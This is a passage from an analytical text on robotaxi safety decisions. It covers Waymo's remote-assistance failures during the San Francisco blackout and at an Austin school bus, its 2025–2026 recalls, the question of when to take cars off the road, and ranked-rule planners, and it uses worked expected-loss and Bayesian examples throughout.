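Outsiders still cannot fully assess Cruise's reasoning. Exponent reviewed the Cruise documents that explained the pullover's purpose and justified where it could end, but the published version of Exponent's report redacts that passage, along with most of the details of how the software ranked collisions. Tesla's seven conditions for a rolling stop were vague, but they gave the public more detail to debate.

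Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting that Cruise had stopped operating and that none of its driving software remained on public roads. The agency had opened the case to find out whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but the recall it relied on to close the case dealt only with what the cars did after hitting something.

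## Asking a remote human: Waymo in the San Francisco blackout and at an Austin school bus

Cruise's remote staff could see and hear that something was wrong, but the car moved without waiting for them. Waymo's cars can instead stop, send a question to a remote agent and wait for the reply. This arrangement failed in two ways within a month. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, agents could not keep up with the questions, and at a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, an agent gave the wrong answer.

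### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and their letters in reply contain much of what the public knows about the job. According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when more context might help it with an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently carry on alone. Waymo's system matches the request with a free agent who has the right certification. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. In harder cases the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the car plans to do next.

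The agent's answer goes back to the car as advice, and the driving software decides whether to use it. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The software keeps working on the question while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves it before the agent replies. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the time the agent spends looking at the scene, is "a matter of seconds".

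Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. This ratio works as long as few cars need help at once, and Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day. Outsiders cannot check those plans. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars.

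Markey's staff also criticised Waymo for using agents abroad, whose median one-way transmission delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the US. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car has already stopped to request help, but the wait for a free agent can matter a great deal.

The companies differ in how they handle slow or missing help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can take cars out of service when the staff have too much work.

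| Company | What remote staff can do | When help is slow or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | The car may wait at a dark traffic light for an answer; if it loses the connection, it can drive on and find a place to pull over |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | The truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest paths | The company can add staff, move requests to another centre or offer fewer cars; a car can pull over by itself |

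Some companies' remote staff can do more than advise the car. Tesla's can drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey.

All seven companies assured Markey that the driving software would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo describes its software as responsible for all real-time driving decisions. The agent is therefore not a driver in the ordinary sense. But Waymo designs the software, writes the questions and supervises the agents, so an agent's mistake is best treated as part of the system. In its inquiry into Waymo and school buses, NHTSA defines the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle".

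### The blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but in some cases the car also asks a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. Waymo introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", as it explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

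Waymo (2026) reported most of the times below to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Cars detect the first dark signals and cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins to call some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
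| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Several accounts of the evening mistake the number of stops for the number of cars and report more than 1,500 stranded robotaxis.

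Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is over four crossings for each of the 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and some of those stops were in general congestion rather than at dark signals. The cars could therefore mostly handle driving through a blackout. But the stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing still, not counting shorter stops.

An average also gives little indication of where a car is stopped. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. Waymo told the commission that it could not speculate about the experience of first responders, and that it knew of two cars first responders had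 moved by hand. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, acknowledged in its filing that the city's records are also incomplete.

The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor reached Waymo's executives almost at once because he had their contact details. Requests from cars and calls from dispatchers had both piled up, so dispatchers who knew which cars were in the way could not reach the people who might have moved them.

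### Why Waymo kept the service running

Waymo continued to carry passengers for almost an hour after the surge began. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told city supervisors in March 2026 that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol is to make sure riders reach their destinations. Another Waymo manager said PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

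The protocol is sensible for a breakdown that affects one car. In a citywide blackout, it favoured the people already in the cars over everyone the cars might block. A remote agent answering questions about a single intersection could not revisit that choice, so someone with authority over the whole fleet had to. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

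That is largely right, although the decision to make a car wait indefinitely for an answer is part of the software. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, questions whether such a wait counts as a safe stopped state, or minimal risk condition. His paper *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the definition of this condition needs a minimum standard. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, one that still depends on a person to take over.

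### What a queue does to the cost of asking

The crosswalk formula assigned a loss of L = 1000 to a missed hazard, D = 10 to a needless wait, and a fixed c to asking. Asking had the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger, p, lay between c/L and 1 − c/D. But c rises during a surge in requests, because a car that asks also has to wait in a queue.

Suppose that 20 agents can answer questions about dark signals and that each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they deal with 40 requests a minute. If 50 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after t minutes there are 10t cars in the queue and a new request has to wait 10t/40 = t/4 minutes. Let a prompt answer cost 1, as before, and let each minute in the queue add 1. Then

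c = 1 + t/4.

| Minutes since the surge began | Wait for an agent | c | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 0.001 and 0.9 |
| 16 | 4 minutes | 5 | 0.005 and 0.5 |
| 28 | 7 minutes | 8 | 0.008 and 0.2 |
| About 36 | Nearly 9 minutes | 9.9 | Never |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows how quickly a good rule can become a bad one. At the start, a car should ask a remote human for help both when p is 0.005 and when it is 0.5. After 28 minutes, it should ask in neither case, though a rule of always asking would still put both cars in the queue. At 0.005, it should cross carefully, for an expected loss of 5 rather than the 8 from asking. At 0.5, it should give up on crossing, which also has an expected loss of 5. At a dark signal, giving up should mean turning away from the intersection and parking somewhere harmless, because the light may stay dark all night.

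The table also understates the delay that asking causes, since it counts only the delay to the car that asks. Each answer takes 1.5 seconds of the team's time, so while there is a backlog, every later request waits 1.5 seconds longer. If the surge lasts another half hour, 1,500 more requests will arrive, and one extra question will add 37.5 minutes to their combined wait. On the scale used here, that delay counts as 37.5, far above the 9.9 at which asking stops being worthwhile.

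Some cars should still ask. In the example, the backlog would never form if one car in five stopped asking, ideally the cars already nearly sure it is safe to go. Software that treats each car separately cannot work this out. Smith makes a similar point about the street, where some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car might have required freeing another first. Smith also suspects that companies in this industry sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

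### Waymo's fixes

Waymo's main remedy is to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars have more context and send fewer requests. When a car sees no lit signal, the signal may be dead, or the software may have missed a working one. Knowing about the outage makes a dead signal much more likely, which lowers p in the formula. If p falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, the car should go without asking even when agents are free.

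But an outage map cannot show whether other drivers will take turns, and Waymo blames some of the stops on those drivers' erratic behaviour. Waymo says its cars will now cross dark intersections "more decisively". That might mean the cars have better information, which would correct a factual problem. It might also mean engineers have raised the level of risk at which a car will go, which would change a value judgement about the people crossing the intersection. Waymo has not said how much of each is involved.

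The company has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help a lot if someone acts on it. Five minutes into the example, only 50 cars are waiting and the delay is 75 seconds, so pausing new trips then would probably be enough. SFCTA reports that Waymo is also creating a form of triage for operational problems. Someone must decide how to rank those problems, such as whether a car in front of a fire station gets help before a car with a frightened passenger.

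None of the fixes in Waymo's filing limits how long a car may stand in a lane waiting for an answer. This is odd, because Waymo's cars are meant to drive on and find a place to pull over if they lose contact altogether. On paper, a car whose request goes unanswered for ten minutes could block traffic for longer than one with no connection. Aurora's rule is better because it covers silence from its staff "for whatever reason".

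Waymo has told the city that it has improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but not by how much. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at the supervisors' hearing in March, Cooper could not give figures for extra staff or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software. Waymo had at first refused to tell the commission how many cars stalled, calling the number a trade secret (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

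Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure there is a backup for catastrophic failures. In the same report, published in Insurance Journal as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman said regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut communications, close roads and create a surge of requests for remote help at the same time, so a map of dark traffic signals would be of limited use.

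### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the second failure, based partly on video from the bus. No one has reported a queue in that case.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

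The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The car had done the right thing until it received remote help. This fault differed from the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall a month earlier, in which cars had moved off because their software determined that they were blocking the bus.

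Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither the lack of a licence nor a delay seems likely to explain the agent's answer. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the stop arms stayed out the whole time, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden them. The NTSB has not explained the answer or determined the probable cause.

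### What "No" could mean

The question combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent could say "No" because the vehicle looked like another kind of bus or because its lights seemed to be off. An agent might also have read "active signals" as turn indicators, or been unable to see the lights and reported that none were visible. The car needed to distinguish between these cases, because failing to see any lights is a much weaker reason to drive on than seeing that the lights are off.

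Other drivers may also have influenced the agent's answer. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent replied, and someone who had just opened the scene could have concluded from the moving traffic that nobody had to stop. This is speculation, but it is a reason to word the question so that the agent looks at the bus itself.

The wording also made "No" the answer that let the car proceed, so a hurried or careless "No" could send it past a bus that still had its stop arms out. Engineers could instead ask the agent to confirm that the stop arms are folded and the lights are off, and let the car move only after a "Yes" to both. They could also add a "can't tell" button that keeps the car where it is. The NTSB does not say whether the agent had such an option.

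Asking about facts was still the right approach. An agent asked "May I go?" must judge the facts, the law and the acceptable risk in a few seconds. If the question is about the stop arms, a rule that engineers have checked in advance can handle the law. The danger is in how the software uses the answer, and here it treated one person's doubtful report as permission to go.

### Should the answer override the car's own evidence?

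The software stopped for the bus, so it presumably had some evidence of a school bus with its signals on. Suppose agents answer correctly 99% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. The chance of a "No" is then 0.01 if the signals are active and 0.99 if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, a "No" should divide the software's odds that the signals are active by 0.99/0.01 = 99.

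If the car was 90% sure, its odds were 9 to 1. After the "No", they are 9/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. With L = 1000 and D = 10, the car should wait whenever p exceeds about 0.99%, so it should still wait.

| Car's belief before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% (go) | 0.001% (go) |
| 50% | 1.0% (just above the limit, so wait) | 0.01% (go) |
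| 90% | 8.3% (wait) | 0.09% (go) |
| 99% | 50% (wait) | 1.0% (just above the limit, so wait) |

A single answer from a very good agent is therefore enough only if the car's initial confidence was about 50% or lower. The Waymo's actual confidence is not public. If it was 90%, one "No" could not justify moving, and there was little point in asking only one agent. In that case, the car should have stayed put or sent the question to a second person.

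The second column of answers assumes that the two agents make mistakes independently. But if glare hides the red lights in the camera images, both may say "No" for the same reason, so the second agent's answer adds little. The same glare may also cause the software's doubts.

Waymo told Markey that its software can reject an agent's suggestions, and Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safeguard may have worked as designed but not covered this kind of error. Waymo's letter describes the refusal of unsafe paths, as with the cyclist. The software can check a path against the objects it detects, but it is harder to check an agent's answer to a question that the software sent because of its own uncertainty. The way past the bus may have looked physically clear, and a collision check does not catch a breach of a traffic rule meant to protect children who have not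 stepped out yet.

A better safeguard would be a hard rule that a car that has detected an extended stop arm with reasonable confidence waits until it sees the arm fold. No remote answer could cancel this rule, but an agent could still tell the car to stop for a bus it had missed. The car would occasionally wait needlessly beside a parked bus with a broken arm, which a more senior agent could resolve.

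### When doubt should mean waiting

At the school bus, waiting would have done little harm and would have ended by itself. Once the children have boarded, the driver folds the stop arms and traffic moves again. Drivers behind expect a car to stop there, and a minute's delay hardly matters when the taxi is empty. If D is 1 rather than 10, the car should wait whenever the risk exceeds about 0.1%, and a car that had even odds would need more than one "No" before moving.

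At a dark signal, nothing similar ends the wait, and the disruption grows as cars build up behind. A short pause to look is good driving, but it needs a time limit and a next step, such as taking turns with other cars as at a four-way stop or leaving by a clear side street. If a fire engine arrives behind the car, the limit should be much shorter.

The same instruction, to stop and ask when unsure, led to too much caution in San Francisco, where cars kept waiting when some of them could have gone, and too little in Austin, where the car stopped waiting too soon. For each type of question, engineers need to decide separately what the car does when it gets no answer and when the answer is doubtful.

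### The people who answer

Remote agents do not have to watch a car for hours in case it makes a mistake, as Uber's test operator did. Their difficulty is that each request concerns a street they have not been watching, and they have a few seconds to understand it. The agent in Novi may never have seen the bus pull up or its arms swing out.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Researchers have observed it in pilots and doctors, and requests for confirmation seem likely to encourage it. An agent who has approved a hundred dark intersections in a row will probably look less carefully at the next. In visual search experiments, people miss rare targets more often than common ones, so a dangerous request is easier to overlook when nearly all the others are harmless.

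The Austin error does not fit this pattern neatly. The car had stopped, and its question suggested a school bus was ahead, so an agent who simply deferred to the machine would have said "Yes". The engineers may have deferred too much to the agent, because they let a one-word answer cancel a correct stop.

Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict, especially when requests pile up. It decertifies an agent immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This removes careless agents, but it may also make agents reluctant to report their own near misses. Aurora describes a policy against retaliation for reporting fatigue or safety concerns, though its staff work 12-hour shifts. Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours, and Tesla's include about seven and a half hours of active work. The companies have not published error rates that would show whether these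 differences matter.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. An audit of training and procedures does not measure how often agents are wrong. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events. It could also add a few recorded scenes with known answers to the working queue each shift and publish the share that agents get wrong. The threshold for trusting a "No" would then be based on a measured figure instead of an assumed 99%.

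### Is asking still worth it?

Neither failure shows that driverless cars should stop asking people for help. Without remote agents, a car that cannot make sense of a scene has to guess or stay stuck until someone drives out to it. On most days the answers arrive within seconds, and the blackout was hard because thousands of similar questions came up in one place on one evening. In Austin, five human drivers at the scene made the same mistake as the Waymo. A company that advertises safer driving should do better than they did, but their mistake suggests that removing the remote agent and copying ordinary drivers would not have protected the children.

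Escalation works best when the person has time to learn something the software cannot. A Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. Cruise's car would not have dragged anyone if it had also stayed where it stopped until an agent directed it to move.

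Waymo has not made this order a general rule. It told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person.

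## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: deciding when to take cars off a road

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests from its cars began to pile up. It faces a similar decision, with more time to make it, whenever its cars repeat a mistake its engineers have not yet fixed. It can leave the cars in service, restrict where or when they drive, or withdraw them. Leaving them in service exposes people to a known fault, but withdrawing them sends some passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often by Waymo's figures.

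A recall does not settle when to take cars off a road. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall may consist of a software update and a form filed with NHTSA, sometimes after the update is complete. The form has space for a chronology and a remedy, but not for a company's reasons for keeping its cars in service in the meantime.

| Fault | First known event | What Waymo did | Position going into December 2026 |
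|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Kept the cars in service while it prepared and installed a fix | NHTSA is examining whether the fix worked; the NTSB has a separate investigation |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | Restricted freeway driving, resumed it after a fix, then withdrew from freeways | No final fix; California's freeway ban is in force |
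| Moving off after losing sight of a police officer | 8 May 2026 | Began updating the software in mid-September | Update completed on 6 November |

### School buses in Austin

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the school-bus fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The rule about priority vehicles predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. A change to the software's factual predictions made the rule override a stop meant to protect children.

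On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the usual schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. The cars kept driving until then. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last dated 14 November, two weeks after the committee's decision.

The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. At least five of the 19 cases came after Waymo had assured the district that a fix was in place, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that Waymo's updates were not working "as intended nor as quickly as required".

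The district asked Waymo to suspend service while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company had milder options. It could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking software to avoid the buses, but as far as he knows it did neither.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo says its cars did better than human drivers even before the fixes. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse, but does not show the calculation. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to publish how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed.

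On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number of incidents is not public (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). At least one later incident had a different cause, the remote agent's wrong answer in January.

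Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the offence. Koopman notes that most of the early reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders.

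### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo acted faster on freeways. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational measures in place. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later issued a recall.

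In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted separately or together. The software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or it did not detect the construction zone. Failing to detect a construction zone is a factual error, but a car could also recognise the zone and enter it because its software gave more weight to avoiding something else. That is a value judgement, which better sensors would not correct. Waymo does not name the other hazards or say how many of the 13 events had each cause.

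Waymo's remedy was new software that was supposed to recognise construction zones better and to "more appropriately prioritize" them over other hazards. Waymo had made a similar change after the school-bus incidents, when it stopped its cars from putting clearing the way above staying still. Some experimental planners have explicit priorities of this kind, but the public learned of Waymo's two only because the company had to explain what had gone wrong.

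An absolute ban on crossing the cones would probably be too strict, because a driver might rightly swerve into an empty closed lane to avoid a pile-up. But such an emergency lasts a few seconds, whereas the recalled cars could continue through the zone at speed. The remedy therefore also made a car slow down when it detected that it "may be" in a construction zone. Slowing down is a sensible response to uncertainty because it does little harm if the software is wrong.

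Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November they were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 9 November three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, California's DMV said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. A partial restriction works only if the company knows where the danger is, and it may not know when road crews close a lane at short notice.

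The following day, highway patrol officers clearing debris from Interstate 280 ran a "traffic break", weaving their cars slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back. A Waymo tried to get past them. Several officers had to block it with their cars, and the patrol had no contact with the company during the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the police.

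### The officer behind the traffic

The third fault led to a crash, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts from the recall filing. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing cars then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the Waymo moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

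A report that Waymo sent to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), appears to describe the same crash, although the day is redacted. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin while the Waymo was moving at 8 mph. An officer had directed the other driver into the junction. Both cars had to be towed, but Waymo reported no injuries. According to the narrative, the Waymo stopped and then proceeded once cross traffic had cleared. The narrative does not mention that an officer had told the car to stop.

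When the software lost sight of the officer, it treated the missing evidence as permission to proceed. A passing lorry is about as likely to block the view when the officer wants the car to wait as when the officer does not, so by Bayes' rule the blocked view should have barely changed the odds that the officer wanted the car to wait.

An instruction becomes less reliable with time. Suppose officers change their signals at random, once every 30 seconds on average. The chance that an instruction to stop still applies t seconds after the car loses sight of the officer is then e^(−t/30), which is about 90% after 3 seconds and 37% after 30. If moving against the instruction is dangerous, with L = 1000 and D = 10 as at the crosswalk, the car should wait until this chance falls to about 1%, which takes more than two minutes. By then it would normally have seen the officer again.

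Uber's software made a related mistake in Tempe when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Cruise's car kept driving even though it had just lost track of a pedestrian.

Waymo could not easily have kept its cars away from this danger, because police may direct traffic at any junction without notice, whereas freeways, or school buses at certain hours, can be avoided. Without grounding the fleet, it could have kept cars away from planned events, or made any car that lost sight of an officer stay put and ask for help. It began installing its update four months after the crash and filed the recall on 19 November, when the update was complete. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how cars should handle manual traffic control.

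### Fewer crashes on average

Waymo's overall record is the main argument for leaving its cars in service. The company analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. None of the incidents in the closed-lane recall caused an injury, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault. A reader commenting on Koopman's article asks whether cars that are less safe in a few rare situations are worth having if they prevent many deaths and injuries overall, and adds that most human drivers commit ten or more moving violations a day.

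Some invented numbers show how this argument could support Waymo's refusal in Austin. Suppose that suspending service at bus hours would remove 50,000 driverless miles a week, and that human drivers would cover all of them. If human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer, have 0.72. The suspension would therefore add

50,000 × (4 − 0.72)/1,000,000 ≈ 0.16

injury crashes a week, or about one every six weeks. Suppose also that Waymo's cars illegally pass one bus a week, and that hitting a child counts 100 times as much as an average injury crash. The suspension would then reduce total harm only if more than about one illegal pass in 600 ended with a child being hit.

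Nobody knows the real figure. Waymo stresses that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But the calculation compares only two options and leaves out safety drivers and routes that avoided the buses. With either, Waymo's cars could have covered nearly all of those miles, and there would have been little case for refusing. The 82% figure therefore supports having the cars on the road, but it does little to justify rejecting a narrow restriction.

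An average can also hide what matters for a particular decision, because it combines quiet streets with freeways and school runs, and one version of the software with another. The August 2025 release showed that a new version can introduce a fault that did not appear in earlier miles. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added more cars. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. With that much growth, the rate of any fault per car has to fall by almost a third to keep the number of incidents steady.

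### What the company owes to particular people

People rely on a stop arm, a row of cones or an officer's raised hand to know that it is safe to be in the road. Children cross in front of a school bus, and workers turn their backs to traffic, because they expect drivers to obey these signals. A car that ignores one endangers the people relying on it, and fewer crashes elsewhere do not make up for that. The law applies the same principle to human drivers, who can be fined for passing a stopped school bus even after thirty years without a crash.

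Passengers' interests also matter in this decision. Elliot Slade was riding home with his fiancée in May when their Waymo sped up through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that he told CBS San Francisco he thought they were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each.

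Acting on this argument from duty could also lead to injuries. If a human driver injures someone on a trip that a Waymo would have made safely, the victim is just as particular a person, even though nobody could have named them in advance. Keeling's distinction between doing harm and allowing it offers one reason to treat the cases differently, because Waymo would cause the injury at the school bus but only fail to prevent the other one. Even so, it would be hard to justify grounding a whole fleet to prevent one illegal pass a year if hundreds of people were injured as a result.

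The argument is much stronger when the company already knows about the fault, knows who is at risk and could protect them without giving up much. All of this was true in Austin once the school district wrote to Waymo. It was less true after the crash with the officer, when Waymo knew about the fault but could not say where it would next put someone at risk.

### Who should decide on a stand-down

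Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to take its cars off the road after proof that they keep breaking a traffic rule, and whether people outside the company should help decide. He also asks how anyone can be confident in a company's claim that it has fixed a fault, given that earlier fixes for the school-bus problem failed.

The Austin school district had video of the violations and was responsible for the children, but it had no authority to do more than make a request. Koopman saw no sign of any consequence from state regulators. In California, by contrast, the DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off all freeways on 11 November 2026, two days after the incident near Burlingame, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway driving in other states as well.

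The DMV could act narrowly because rules it adopted in April 2026 allow it to restrict part of a company's operations. In 2023, by contrast, it suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. A narrow restriction takes less away from passengers, which lowers D in the threshold formula, so a regulator can justify it on weaker evidence of danger. Waymo's cars still make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

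Koopman also suggests a system like the penalty points on a human driver's licence, in which enough dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating or to exclude certain conditions. A person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence. The comparison is not quite fair, since a fleet of thousands meets far more buses than one person. Counting violations per bus encountered would correct for this, but a regulator would need data that companies rarely publish. A regulator also has a reason to be stricter with a fleet, because every car with the same software may have the same fault. Three Waymos entered the closure near Burlingame. A company could at least agree in advance that when one car enters a closed lane, the others must avoid that stretch of road until someone has checked it.

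A stand-down also needs a condition for ending it. California's order lasts until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", but it gives no numerical threshold. The eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November amount to about one every 4.6 days. At that rate, and with the same amount of freeway driving, the chance of two weeks without an incident would be about 5%, so two such weeks would be fair evidence that a new fix had helped at all. Showing with similar confidence that it had cut the rate by at least 90% would take about 20 weeks without an incident. In June, Waymo began returning its cars to freeways nine days after it started installing the previous fix, though it had presumably tested the software before then.

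Even 20 weeks may be too few, because the calculation assumes that incidents are independent, and several cars can have incidents at the same closure. Waymo can collect some of the evidence without putting unsupervised cars near road workers, because it is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The specialists would have to wait until it was clear what the software was about to do before they intervened, and Waymo would have to count each intervention at a closed lane as a failure.

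## Planners that state their priorities: ranked rules and risk weights

Some experimental planners state their priorities in a form that people can read and dispute before a car drives, whereas Waymo's became public only after its cars had made mistakes. One design, a rulebook, ranks rules so that more important ones override less important ones. Another, a planner built in Munich, gives numerical weights to several ideas of fairness and adds up the results.

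### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the ranked approach, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority among them.

A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where an outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene. Zero means the car complied, and a higher score means a worse violation. Censi and colleagues focus mostly on how a rule scores violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, a crude rule would score 1 if the car ever exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, but then a car that had to exceed it briefly would have no reason to slow down again. A better score is the time spent above the limit. For collisions, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Under that rule,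 a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes hard to reduce the impact, unlike Uber's test car in Tempe.

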